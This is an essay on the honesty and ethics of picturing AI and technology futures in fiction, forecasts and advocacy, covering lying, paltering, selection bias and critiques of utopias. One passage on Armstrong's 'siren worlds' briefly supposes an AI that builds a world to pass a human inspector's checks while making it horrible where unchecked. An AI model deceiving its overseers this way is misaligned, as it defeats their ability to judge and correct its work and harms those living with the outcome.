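# The ethics and honesty of depicting transformative technology futures in fiction and advocacy

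## What counts as an honest picture of the future

Depictions of transformative technology futures describe how society might change under a powerful new technology. They include novels, films, dated forecasts, policy plans and essays by company executives. Thomas More published *Utopia*, which gave the genre its name, in 1516, and much current writing of this kind concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Readers cannot yet check an account of 2040, but some of them vote, invest, choose careers or draft laws with such an account in mind. An author's ethical obligations to those readers depend on what kind of account the author has offered.

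*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, where Karnofsky (2016) set it out in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His colleague Muehlhauser later reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, so it helps to take the comparison literally. Smartphones, for example, changed a good deal but would not qualify.

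That definition is about effects, whereas *superintelligence* is about ability. It means AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. An AI system could transform an economy without being superintelligent, because it could still be poor at many things. *Misaligned AI* is AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by the security association ASIS International, also counts goals that conflict with the intentions of "society more broadly". An AI that faithfully served a criminal would be misaligned only under this broader definition.

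A *utopia* is a described society that its author presents as far better than the present one, and a *dystopia* is one that its author presents as far worse. The author may be wrong in either case, so a utopia could be a wretched place to live. A *eutopia* is a future that really is very good, even though it might strike readers today as strange or repellent. (The title of Thomas More's *Utopia* puns on the Greek for "no place" and "good place".)

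### What the author vouches for

A novelist, a forecaster and a campaigner can describe the same future in the same words while committing to different claims about it. Depictions fall into four kinds according to those claims.

In fiction, the author makes no claim about what will happen. The author of a *scenario forecast* claims that a dated, step-by-step story is one plausible course of events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents its story of superhuman AI as a best guess and says it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". A *recommended scenario* can look identical, dates and all, but it describes what its authors think should happen. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for instance, governments hold off superintelligence until 2040, a story that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes as "a wish list". The author of an *advocacy essay* makes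 claims about the world in their own voice and asks readers to accept them, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, did in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024).

### Lying, deceiving and making things up

There is no agreed definition of lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats one as traditional: to lie is to make a statement one believes to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. Under this definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He has lied because he believes this is false, even though the comrade turns out to be there. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who sincerely predicts a cure that never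 arrives is mistaken but has not lied.

*Deceiving* means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but an attempt to deceive has to succeed to count as deceiving. A person can also deceive without saying anything false, or anything at all. Kant's example is a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

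On the traditional definition, a liar must believe that what he says is false. This fits the future badly, because people who write about 2035 seldom think their claims are false. More often they do not know. The definition also implies that someone who thought claims about an undecided future were neither true nor false could never lie about it. Some philosophers define lying more broadly. Thomas Carson holds that it is enough if the speaker does not believe his statement or thinks it probably false. Seana Shiffrin holds that agnostics who assert things "without qualification" tell lies. Others have proposed a similar change to the definition of deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with Michael, who has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe, convinces Gertrude that it is, and turns out to be wrong. Not every philosopher agrees that Michael has deceived her,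 but his case is very close to that of someone who promises a medical breakthrough by a given year without having any view on whether it will come.

The Elizabethan poet Sir Philip Sidney gave the classic answer to the long-standing charge that fiction is a kind of lying because its writers set down things they do not believe. In a work that the Poetry Foundation reprints as an *Essay on Poetic Theory*, he argued that to lie is to affirm as true what is false. Astronomers, historians and physicians can hardly avoid error, because they affirm things about the stars, the past and the effects of medicines, but the poet "nothing affirms, and therefore never lies". No child who sees "Thebes" painted on an old door at the theatre believes that the door is Thebes, and a lawyer who sets out a hypothetical case under made-up names is not lying about anyone.

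People quote the second half of Sidney's argument less often. He wrote that the poet labours to tell "not what is or is not, but what should or should not be", and that poetry teaches virtue and moves people to it. If so, the poet endorses a view of what is worth wanting. Sidney also conceded that poetry, when people abuse it, can do more hurt than "any other army of words". His defence clears the storyteller of lying about facts, but not of giving bad advice.

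Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, worked out how a writer can use ordinary words with their ordinary meanings and still affirm nothing. He set a *New York Times* news report beside the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a young officer potters in a Dublin garden in April 1916. The reporter is making assertions, and assertion has rules:

- The speaker commits herself to the truth of what she says.
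- She must be in a position to give evidence or reasons for it.
- It must not already be obvious to both sides.
- She commits herself to believing it.

None of these rules binds Murdoch, so she has made no error if no such officer ever existed. On Searle's account, she is pretending to assert. He distinguishes pretending to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service, which is meant to deceive, from pretending to be Nixon in a game of charades, which is not. Fiction is the second kind of pretence. Conventions shared by writer and reader suspend the rules of assertion without changing what the words mean. Someone who had never learned those conventions would think every novel was full of lies.

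Searle rejected the rival idea that a novelist performs a separate act called storytelling, because every sentence would then need a second, fictional meaning for readers to learn. Philosophers still argue about this, but the two points that matter most for pictures of the future do not depend on it. The first is that a text is fiction because of its author's intention, not its wording. The second is that fiction suspends the usual rules of assertion only in part. Searle tests what an author has committed himself to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake in inventing Dr Watson, but he would have made one if he had sent Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route. What counts as a mistake also depends on genre, so a trip to an invisible planet in a microsecond is fine in *Slaughterhouse-Five* and absurd in a Holmes story. Novelists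 also make real assertions in their books, as Tolstoy did with the remark about happy families that opens *Anna Karenina*, and they convey serious messages that they never state. Searle admitted that there was no general theory of how they convey such messages.

"It's only a story" is a good defence for invented people and events, but a weak one for everything else in the book. It can fail completely if a novelist intends readers to think that the novel is a true story in disguise. The traditional definition of lying counts this as a lie, though philosophers who think that lying requires an assertion would call it some other form of deceit.

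### Misleading without a false sentence

An author can mislead with sentences that are all true, or at least defensible. Four ways of doing this matter for writing about the future.

The simplest way to mislead with true statements is to imply something false. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this a *palter*, and most do not count it as a lie, although it is plainly an attempt to deceive. A company could palter about medicine by truthfully announcing that its AI had designed forty cancer drugs and leaving readers to assume that the drugs worked.

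Selective omission is harder to judge, because every description leaves out almost everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a dispute over whether withholding information is deception at all, since keeping people ignorant differs from making them mistaken. Not knowing the capital of Estonia, for example, is better than being sure it is Riga. Joseph Ellin's sensible test, according to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, is that withholding information counts as deception when it leads someone to a false conclusion. A film about a world after cancer need not mention drug prices. But if its makers know that the treatment would reach only the rich, and they show only recovered patients, rich and poor alike, audiences are likely to conclude wrongly that everyone could get it.

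A forecast can also mislead by being more precise than the evidence supports. Under Searle's rules a speaker must have grounds for what she asserts, so when she names a year she implies that she has grounds for choosing it over the years around it. Usually she doesn't. Suppose a forecaster thinks that some event has no chance of happening before 2033, a 10% chance of happening in 2033, 12% in 2034, 14% in 2035, and smaller chances in each of many later years. She can honestly say that 2035 is the most likely year, but she also thinks it 64% likely that the event will not have happened by the end of 2035. Readers who see only "2035" will badly misunderstand her view. Something like this happened with *AI 2027*. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI (artificial general intelligence,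 roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) and that their median dates were somewhat later. They had told readers from the start that they were depicting one of many possible futures, but people presumably remembered the year in the title.

A frame misleads by settling which questions get asked. The question "Which cancers will AI cure first?" asserts nothing, but a reader who starts to answer it has already accepted that AI will cure some. A set of scenarios can do this too. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built five scenarios for advanced AI from two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control development. These choices are reasonable, but they steer readers toward asking how fast AI will progress and how many actors will control it, and away from other questions, such as who should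 receive the gains or whether anyone should build the most capable systems at all. Of the four, frames fit the definition of deception least well, since a reader may finish with no false belief, only a narrower list of questions. Every author has to use a frame, but an honest one can at least tell readers what it leaves out.

### One sentence, four authors

The sentence "By 2035 AI had cured most cancers" is vague about what was achieved and who achieved it. "Most cancers" might mean most types of the disease, most cases or most patients. "Cured" might mean that a treatment exists or that people are getting it. "AI had cured" leaves out the chemists, trial volunteers and regulators. This vagueness is acceptable in a novel, but elsewhere it can let writers imply more than they could defend.

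A novelist who writes that cancer has been cured by 2035 is only pretending to assert it. She owes nobody evidence, and she has made no mistake if 2035 arrives and oncology wards are full. She is still responsible for keeping to the conventions of her genre. A single pill that cures every tumour overnight would be a mistake in a realistic hospital novel, but not in a fairy tale. She is also responsible for any serious message the book conveys, for instance that people should stop worrying about the risks of AI because the cures will be worth it. If she writes in an afterword that she expects all this to happen, she is making an ordinary assertion, and the rules for assertions apply in full.

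An author who describes a cure for cancer by 2035 in a scenario forecast is vouching that it is plausible. They need not believe the cure will come by then, but they must believe it could come by the route they describe, and be able to give reasons. Readers can find some faults on the day of publication, such as a story that starts human trials in 2034 and reports ten-year survival in 2035. Other faults become clear only later. One missed date is weak evidence against an author who offered the scenario as one of many possible courses, but repeated misses in the same direction are strong evidence. The author must also be honest about the odds. If they call the scenario their best guess but privately give it a one in fifty chance, they are lying about their own opinion, even if the cure arrives on time.

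Someone who writes a scenario to recommend a plan makes a more complicated commitment. The AI Futures Project separates its two parts for its own plan: carrying out the plan is a recommendation, while the "subsequent effects depicted are predictions". If the cancer sentence appears in such a scenario, its writer claims that the course is worth choosing and that, if governments and companies took it, most cancers would be curable by about 2035. She does not claim that they will take it, so she was not wrong if they ignore her and cancer persists. She is responsible for the link between the policy and the cure, and for any costs she left out of the story. She is also responsible for whether anyone could carry out the plan, because a plan that nobody could follow is a poor recommendation. The AI Futures Project accepted that burden in its launch post, calling its scenario "plausible enough to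 aim for".

An advocacy essay has no convention like fiction's that suspends the rules of assertion. It would normally put a prediction in the future tense, such as "By 2035 AI will have cured most cancers", and Searle's rules apply to that claim as they do to a news report. The author commits himself to its truth, needs evidence for it, and must believe it. If he has no idea whether it is true, then by Shiffrin's standard he is lying, even if events later prove him right. Many advocates would write "could" instead, which commits them to very little, since almost no evidence available before 2035 would show that AI *could not* have done it. But an author who chooses "could" expecting readers to hear "will" has implied the stronger claim and owes them evidence for it.

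## The case for distrusting attractive futures

An author can sincerely believe a description of the future, follow every convention of its genre, and still give readers a poor guide to what would be good. One cause is *wish-fulfilment*, choosing the features of an imagined world because they please the author, and not because they are likely or good for others. People who distrust attractive futures think that most authors who write them work this way. On this view, readers of a pleasant account of 2060 learn more about what its author wanted than about 2060.

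### Happiness as relief

*Tribune*, a left-wing British weekly, published the classic statement of the case in December 1943. It appeared under a pseudonym and may be cited as Freeman (1943), but Peter Davison, who edited George Orwell's complete works, later attributed it to Orwell, then the magazine's literary editor. Writers quote it under two titles, "Can Socialists Be Happy?" and "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun". Some date it to 20 December and others to 24 December, which is more likely because it was a Friday, the day *Tribune* came out.

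Orwell began with the Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol*, who seemed to him to be enjoying themselves, unlike the people in any utopia he had read. He put this down to contrast, because the Cratchits are poor, Christmas comes only once a year, and for once they have enough to eat. He thought that writers who tried to describe permanent happiness had all failed. He agreed that everyone wants to abolish the war, dirt, disease and overwork that H. G. Wells left out of his imagined worlds, but he doubted that anyone wanted to live in those worlds. He found Swift's attack on human folly in *Gulliver's Travels* devastating, but thought even Swift could not make his ideal creatures appealing. These are the Houyhnhnms, wise horses who live without quarrels or passion and seem rather glad to die. Preachers could terrify a congregation with hell, but when they described heaven they fell back on jewels,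 hymns and words like "bliss".

Orwell concluded that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except as relief from effort or pain. This would explain why pictures of paradise change from age to age. When most people were overworked and poor, they pictured heaven as a place of endless rest, paved with gold. Medieval songs about spring were so cheerful because spring meant milk, fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork in a smoky hut. But relief wears off, so an author who makes it permanent removes the contrast that made it pleasant. Orwell compared the creators of utopias to a man with toothache who "thinks happiness consists in not having toothache".

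Orwell's comparison implies that people picture the future as relief from what they lack, and that such relief can't make anyone happy for long. His evidence for the first claim is fairly good, since what people lacked does match what they put in heaven. His only evidence for the second is that he found the books he surveyed dreary, and a dull chapter about heaven is weak evidence about what it would be like to live there.

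Orwell's own conclusion was also milder than people sometimes make it. He still wanted socialists to work for a better world, but he told them that their real aim was human brotherhood and that happiness might always be a by-product. In 1943 people wanted peace, although the world had never had it and they could not have described a peaceful world in detail. Orwell still thought that stopping the slaughter was a good objective. He wanted socialists to predict "only in broad terms", because "detailed prophecy is not our business".

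### How wishes get into the picture

Orwell's man with toothache thinks happiness consists in not having toothache. An author who works the same way imagines a future by removing a list of grievances, so the result depends on what is on the list. An author who has always had money but hates meetings may carefully abolish meetings and give no thought to rent. This author hasn't lied and may not notice the omission, because people seldom think about problems they have never had.

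An imagined world can also end up fitted to one person. Scientific American's *Visions of a Better World* asked scientists to describe their utopias, and the physicist Peter Woit answered that everyone else would have as few problems and as much to enjoy as he did. The wish is generous, and many people would gain if it came true, but it makes his life the standard for everyone, including people who would find that life unbearable. Another scientist said instead that people in the future may pursue things we don't have words for yet.

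Authors who want to persuade have a further reason to distort, because they don't want to frighten anyone. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009), who is best known for his warnings about superintelligence, admitted to having done this. He had designed his serious proposals for a better world to look "sober and safe and sane", with everything voluntary and nothing loud or absurd enough to bother the neighbours. He later suspected that he had been writing good news for people in constant danger of death and injury, and that people with nothing to fear might want something else. Orwell thought Swift's horses had a similar problem, because they are mainly concerned with avoiding fuss.

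Depictions of attractive futures can also leave out the people whose work supports them. In Thomas More's *Utopia*, citizens work six hours a day, partly because everybody works, but slaves do the butchering and the dirtiest kitchen jobs. More at least mentions the slaves. When a modern author describes a city full of leisure without saying who unblocks the drains, readers cannot tell whether machines do the work or the author has left out the workers. An author who has AI do all the work but never says who owns it leaves a similar gap.

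*Fun Theory*, a guide on the forum LessWrong to what would make a future worth living in, describes a related mistake. People often propose to maximise one thing that humans value and forget the rest. If that thing is pleasure, the result is a population that sits still forever while something stimulates the right parts of their brains. Nobody there learns, loves or attempts anything difficult. An author who cares about one value above all others may not notice that the rest are missing.

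### Why the best-looking future disappoints

Even if an author has no private wishes and makes only honest, random mistakes, attractive futures will still mislead, because the author picks the one that looks best.

Imagine that the author considers 100 possible futures. Each has a true value, V, which is how good it would really be. The author cannot see V. They see an apparent value, A, which is the true value plus an error of judgement, E:

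A = V + E

Suppose V and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 0 is then an average future and a score of 2 is an excellent one. Since variances add, A has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the best-looking of 100 futures will seem to be worth about 1.41 × 2.51, or roughly 3.5. But V and E contribute equally to the spread of A, so on average half of any high score is error, and the real value of that future is about 1.8.

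The author's judgement is not biased about any single future. If they had picked one at random, they would have been as likely to undervalue it as to overvalue it. The bias comes from choosing the winner, because a future is more likely to come top if the author has made a mistake in its favour. It also changes with the number of futures and the size of the errors:

| Futures considered | Standard deviation of errors | Best-looking future seems worth | It is worth, on average |
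| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The last two rows compare a good judge with a bad one who is looking at similar futures. The bad judge picks a future that seems twice as good as the good judge's pick but is worth half as much. If several authors present their favourite futures and one seems far better than the others, it may seem so because its author is the worst judge in the group. Nobody can observe the true values of futures 50 years away, so the size of the errors is unknown, but they are presumably not small.

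However, these numbers justify only a discount. A future worth 1.8 is still far better than average, and the chance that the best-looking of the 100 is worse than average is about 1%. The effect also applies to the worst-looking future, which will seem to be worth about −3.5 but will really be worth about −1.8. Anyone who discounts the most attractive picture on these grounds should therefore discount the most frightening one too.

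The case becomes much stronger if some futures look good *because* of something that makes them bad. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called such futures "siren worlds" in his 2014 post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*. He imagined an AI that designs a world to satisfy whatever criteria a human inspector will apply, while making it horrible in ways the inspector will not check. The AI serves only to show that such worlds can exist. If they can, someone who searches every possible world for the most appealing one may choose a siren world even if nobody designed it to deceive them.

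Suppose we change the example so that one future in every 100 is a siren, which seems to be worth 5 but is really worth −5. An author who considers 100 futures has a 63% chance of meeting at least one siren and will nearly always prefer it to the rest, so the future they choose is worth about −2.4 on average. An author who considers only ten will meet a siren about one time in ten, and their choice is worth about +0.5 on average. Armstrong similarly concluded that a limited or imperfect search, or one that stops at a world that is good enough, is safer than looking for the most attractive world.

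Authors, publishers and readers all select among imagined futures, though usually without ranking them formally. Authors cut whatever bored or upset the people who read their drafts, publishers pick the drafts they like, and readers recommend the books that moved them. Each of these choices favours appeal, and none tests whether the future would be good to live in. Asking more readers helps only if their errors differ, and readers who share the author's tastes will make the same mistakes.

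### A better world in which the author is out of place

If wishes are the problem, an author could try to work against them. Yudkowsky did this as a writing exercise. He started from the thought that Benjamin Franklin, dropped into the 21st century, would probably agree that life had improved but find a good deal of it disgusting and frightening. The past can shock us too, since a man in a film from 1950 may slap a woman and nobody on screen minds much. Yudkowsky expected a good future to shock people today in the same way because it would be better, not because it hid some dark secret. He wanted to imagine a eutopia, unlike the reassuring and dull utopias of literature.

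So Yudkowsky set out to invent a better world in which he would be out of place. He ruled out a world where libertarians and science enthusiasts like him could feel smug about how well their ideas had worked. He also ruled out making the world worse on purpose. Whenever he thought of an idea that was arguably good but offended him, he added it. For example, the world has no science textbooks. Talking about science in public is rude, for the same reason that giving away a film's ending is, and people have to earn their knowledge through trials and rituals. This offended him about as much as anything he could invent, because he had always cherished the idea that science belongs to everyone.

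He thought the result worked better, at least in his imagination, than anything he had ever proposed seriously. Then it began to persuade him that textbooks might really take the fun out of science, and that personal competition, which had once appalled him, might be a legitimate motive. He even began to worry about peace, democracy and market economies. He wrote that it took serious effort to resist the pull of a place he had built to keep himself out.

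One explanation is that his old views were narrow, and the exercise showed him that good worlds come in more varieties than he had supposed. Another is that anyone who spends long enough imagining a world in detail will grow fond of it, whatever is in it. His account can't settle which is right, and he was in a poor position to tell. Also, although he no longer required ideas to be comfortable, he still kept only those that seemed to him arguably good, so his errors of judgement could affect his choices as easily as before.

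This is one man's report about one unpublished setting. He said he could not repeat the effect, and he had not seen readers react the same way to Iain M. Banks's Culture novels or John C. Wright's Golden Oecumene, two well-known fictional utopias. He suspected that the danger is greatest when a world fits a single person too well, which he had set out to avoid.

He followed this up in the same month with a warning, *Seduced by Imagination*. He had spent weeks explaining why fictional paradises are so dreary, and he now asked readers not to use the explanation to write an extremely seductive one. One reason was that the evidence about the future is weak, so an honest view of it ought to be vague, even though vagueness is usually a fault in an argument. The vivid details in a story are made up by the author. He also worried that someone who dwells on an imagined future can lose interest in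 their actual life. This is most tempting just after life has gone badly, when they also need hope the most. He advised comparing the present with the past instead, which people know much better and which mostly makes the present look good. Yet he accepted that people need some reason to look forward to the future, and he ended by asking readers whether the abstract account he had already given was enough. The question is fair, because his warning rests largely on his own experience, and the right amount of detail may differ a lot between people.

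### What several hundred people thought

Orwell and Yudkowsky mostly reported their own reactions. Karnofsky, in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, describes trying to find out what other people think. He looked for social scientists who study which ideal societies appeal to whom, but found mainly literary scholars. So he collected descriptions of utopias, wrote some of his own, and asked several hundred people online to rate the most appealing ones. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

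The winning description was of a society built around freedom. People could do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else's life, and they could buy or sell anything and choose their children's education. Technology had made everyone rich enough to afford what they wanted. The result surprised Karnofsky, because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left, and a utopia he had written around government did very badly. A version of the freedom description that did not mention happiness, wealth or fulfilment came third.

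The winning description also ended by saying that everyone feels "happy, wealthy, and fulfilled", with strong friendships and enjoyable days. It told respondents that the society had worked, so they didn't have to judge whether it would. Strikingly, it still averaged less than 4 out of 5. But an average like that doesn't mean respondents recoiled from it, and a few sentences in a survey are a poor substitute for a novel. The poll supports the claim that nobody has written a description that most people love, but it is much weaker evidence for Orwell's claim that utopias repel people.

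Karnofsky blames the low scores on three features that he thinks nearly every detailed utopia has:

- Utopias sound *dull*, because conflict and difficulty give people much of their satisfaction and hold many of their friendships together. (Karnofsky credits this point to Orwell's essay, although he dates it to 1948.)
- They sound *homogeneous*. An author can describe only a few ways of living, and any one way of living appeals to a small part of the population. Readers then imagine everybody having to live like that.
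- They sound *alien*, because people value many things about their present lives that they could not easily name, and in an invented world something always seems to be missing.

Karnofsky's main example is *Walden Two*, the 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. People in its community work four hours a day, eat and sleep well, and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. Karnofsky grants that each of these would be an improvement for most people, but when he pictures the whole he sees fake smiles and people wondering what it is all for. He likes it even less when he learns that the community raises children in common and forbids personal thanks. An author can avoid this reaction by being abstract, as the freedom description is, but then readers have nothing to picture and the utopia doesn't move them. Different readers will also be put off by different things. In *Utopia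 links*, Karnofsky recommends a short story with the remark that some readers will think it describes a utopia and others a dystopia.

The selection argument holds that the chosen future looks *too* attractive, while Karnofsky and Orwell complain that utopias are unattractive. Both can be true because people want different things. An author who fits a world to their own wishes will find it delightful, and people with other wishes will find it dull or sinister. Yudkowsky's own invention drew him in, while readers of *Walden Two* want to get out. So the readers who ought to worry are those who share the author's tastes, since disliking a utopia gives some protection against it.

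### The political objection

Two philosophers who had watched the politics of the 20th century argued that pictures of an ideal society become dangerous when someone with power tries to create that society.

Karl Popper argued against blueprints for an ideal society in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He contrasted "utopian" social engineers, who design the ideal society first and then reshape everything to match it, with "piecemeal" engineers, who look for the worst evils of the society they have and fight those. He objected that carrying out a blueprint requires giving a few people a great deal of power. Rebuilding a whole society also causes hardship to many, so the planners will have to ignore complaints, including those that would show them the plan is failing. The work takes longer than a lifetime, and if the next generation of planners wants a different ideal, the suffering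 will have been for nothing. And when everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

In a 1947 lecture called *Utopia and Violence* he added that no scientific method exists for choosing ultimate ends, so people with rival blueprints cannot settle their differences by argument and are likely to use force. He recommended working to remove concrete miseries, partly because people agree about those much more readily than about ideals.

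Another result from Karnofsky's survey in *Visualizing Utopia* bears on this last claim. Single properties of a utopia scored far better than whole utopias. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" all averaged 4.5 or more. Each describes the absence of an evil. Popper would have expected these to score well, and so perhaps would Orwell, given his toothache comparison. But respondents can easily approve of a world without hunger, and they might well disagree about how to get there.

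Isaiah Berlin made a more fundamental objection in *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) and elsewhere. He held that some genuine goods conflict with one another. Complete liberty for the strong is incompatible with equality for the weak, and a judge cannot always be both perfectly just and merciful. If he is right, a society that contains every good in full is as incoherent as a round square. An author who describes such a society has either failed to notice a conflict or settled it without telling the reader who lost. Berlin also feared that people seeking a perfect and final solution would think no sacrifice too great for eternal harmony, and he warned that they would make the sacrifices without ever reaching the harmony.

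Karnofsky, who says he does not know Popper's and Berlin's arguments well, is not convinced that imagining a good future leads people to think that the end justifies the means. He notes that strong views about how others should live today can also lead to violence. He opposes that reasoning wherever it appears and regards it as a separate topic. He's right that plenty of people have been ruthless without any utopia in mind. But he doesn't address Berlin's point that the greater the good people expect, the more harm they can justify to get it. Someone who expects a perfect society that lasts for ever can justify almost anything, far more than someone who wants a higher minimum wage.

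The objection is strongest against an author who recommends a detailed future that would take central power to bring about, and weak against a novelist who describes a pleasant town without proposing anything.

### How much distrust the case supports

Suspicion of comfortable futures is not a reason to trust shocking ones. In the post that described his exercise, Yudkowsky called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non sequiturs. Far more changes would make the world worse than would make it better, so only a very few of the things that would disturb us about a future would be signs of progress. A society that took all children from their parents at birth would shock most readers, but that is no reason to want it. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could plan a real future by asking what scares them, and he offered the method only as a way of writing better fiction.

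It is also a mistake to judge a picture of the future by its origin. People wished for an end to smallpox because it was killing them, a clear case of Orwell's toothache, and their wish came true in the late 1970s. People may have stopped noticing the relief, as Orwell would have predicted, but they are still better off than their ancestors. Knowing that an author's wishes shaped a future is a reason to look for what those wishes left out, such as the people who would be worse off, but not a reason to think the future would be bad.

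Karnofsky poses the most serious challenge, agreeing with much of the case but drawing a different conclusion. He thinks utopias are hard to describe because of the nature of descriptions, and that this difficulty shows the limits of our imagination and isn't evidence that a much better world is impossible. He thinks today's world is much better on the whole than the world of 1,000 years ago, but a description of it would probably have sounded like a horrible dystopia to most people living then. People get used to big changes by living through them a step at a time, and some refuse changes that others accept. A reader who meets the end result all at once has had no chance to adjust or refuse.

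If even a very good future would sound dull, uniform and strange to us, then the fact that every described utopia sounds that way is no evidence against a good future, because we would expect it whether or not one was possible. This does not help the author of any particular utopia, however. If readers cannot recognise a good future from a description, their enjoyment of the description is not much evidence that the future it depicts is good.

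## The case for describing good futures anyway

Pleasant descriptions are a poor guide to which futures would be good, but an author who describes only bad futures also misleads readers. Anyone deciding how to treat a risky technology has to weigh its possible gains against its possible losses, and leaving out the gains distorts the decision as much as leaving out the losses.

Karnofsky argues that people who can picture nothing better than today's world with a little less poverty each year will see a global catastrophe only as a disaster for those who live through it. He thinks they should also count the loss of the much better long-run future that could have followed. He also worries about the belief that progress is pointless because people will create a new problem for every one they solve. He finds this belief tempting at a time when most writing about the future is fiction and "the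 dystopias are acclaimed masterworks while the utopias are creepy slogs". Readers could easily take the higher quality of dystopian fiction as evidence that technology leads to bad futures.

The value of preventing extinction depends partly on how good the future could be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rest of history would be worth 100 if life went on much as it is now, and 0 if humanity died out. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth 1. If people could build a future worth 1,000, the same cut is worth 10. A government that never considers the better future will turn down protection worth paying for.

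But a large prize also makes gambling look better. Suppose a technology leads to a good future worth G, except that with probability p it leads to extinction. Using it beats carrying on as now, which is worth S, when

(1 − p) × G > S, or p < 1 − S/G

If S is 100, people who value the good future at 110 should accept a risk of up to about 9%, while those who value it at 1,000 should accept up to 90%. This illustrates Berlin's fear about utopias.

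That alarming result depends on the assumption that people must gamble now or never. If waiting ten years would cut the risk from 10% to 2%, and the good future would still be available, then going ahead now is worth 900 and waiting is worth 980, minus any loss from the delay. Rushing would make sense only if that loss were more than about 80, which is most of what the status quo would ever be worth. A hopeful picture can therefore be an argument for patience, as long as its author mentions that waiting is possible.

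People also need something to aim at. Astral Codex Ten argues that governments cannot regulate AI sensibly, or even react to it, without knowing what they want, and that hardly anyone can say what success would look like. A voter with a good future in mind can ask where a proposal to ban data centres or retrain workers leads and whether that is any better. Orwell's "broad terms" are not enough for this, because human brotherhood, though a fine aim, is too general to help a minister decide whether to license a data centre.

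### Pointing beyond what people know

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay *Actually possible* (2021), tries to convey how good life could become without describing it in much detail. He compares the gap between a repaired version of today's world and the best possible future to the gap between being asleep and being awake. He also means "possible" literally, since no known physics rules out such a future, just as none ruled out laptops before anyone had built one.

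Carlsmith divides utopias into *concrete* and *sublime*. A concrete utopia is one that people can picture, like his friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. Carlsmith objects that such utopias are too small. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined great apes debating whether to evolve into humans and listing unlimited bananas as an advantage. The apes would have been right about the bananas but missed nearly everything else. Descriptions of a sublime utopia avoid this mistake by stressing how far it lies beyond our understanding, but they may give people nothing to picture. When a utopia is concrete, like a heaven full of hymns, people who dislike it at least know what they are rejecting.

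To keep some content in the description, Carlsmith starts from the best moments of people's lives and asks readers to imagine going much further in the same direction. His model is Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008), in which a possible future self writes to a human alive today. The future self asks the human to remember such a moment, admits that human words cannot describe what lies beyond it, and pleads with the human to make that life possible by defeating death, expanding the mind and raising well-being.

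Bostrom admits in the letter how little he can show, and he doesn't describe housing or government. His evidence is thin but real, since anyone who has had a wonderful moment knows that a brain can produce one. Carlsmith infers that brains, or other physical systems, could go much further. That seems plausible, because small changes in brain chemistry already alter people's experience enormously. But Orwell's point about the Cratchits is a problem for this method. Their Christmas dinner shows that people can be that happy for an evening, and Orwell thought they managed it only because it lasted just one evening. Getting from wonderful moments to a wonderful life needs a further argument. Carlsmith guesses that if he is wrong, it will be because human values don't extend that far, not because better states of mind are impossible.

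Carlsmith wants people to remember what is at stake and avoid destroying it. He doesn't want them to spend much time now on the details of utopia, which he would leave to a wiser and safer species.

### From no cancer to nothing but pleasure

Karnofsky wanted to help readers picture a good future without asking them to accept any single version. He described a range of worlds, from the familiar to the very strange, and assumed whatever wealth, technology and good policy each would need. He expected none of them to satisfy most people, but hoped each reader would find some point on the range that satisfied them.

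The most conservative version of a good future is today's world without cancer, and few people would object to it. Readers can then remove other things they consider plainly bad, such as hunger, racism, or nonconsensual violence. This future keeps nearly everything people value, but it won't inspire anyone very much.

At the radical end of Karnofsky's range, everyone is as happy as possible all the time. They might be in a stupor, or calmly enlightened, or reliving one nice moment for ever, with no memory of the earlier times to make it boring. This world has no suffering or frustration, but also almost nothing that people today would recognise as their lives. Many readers would call it a dystopia. Karnofsky includes it to mark the end of the range and does not recommend it.

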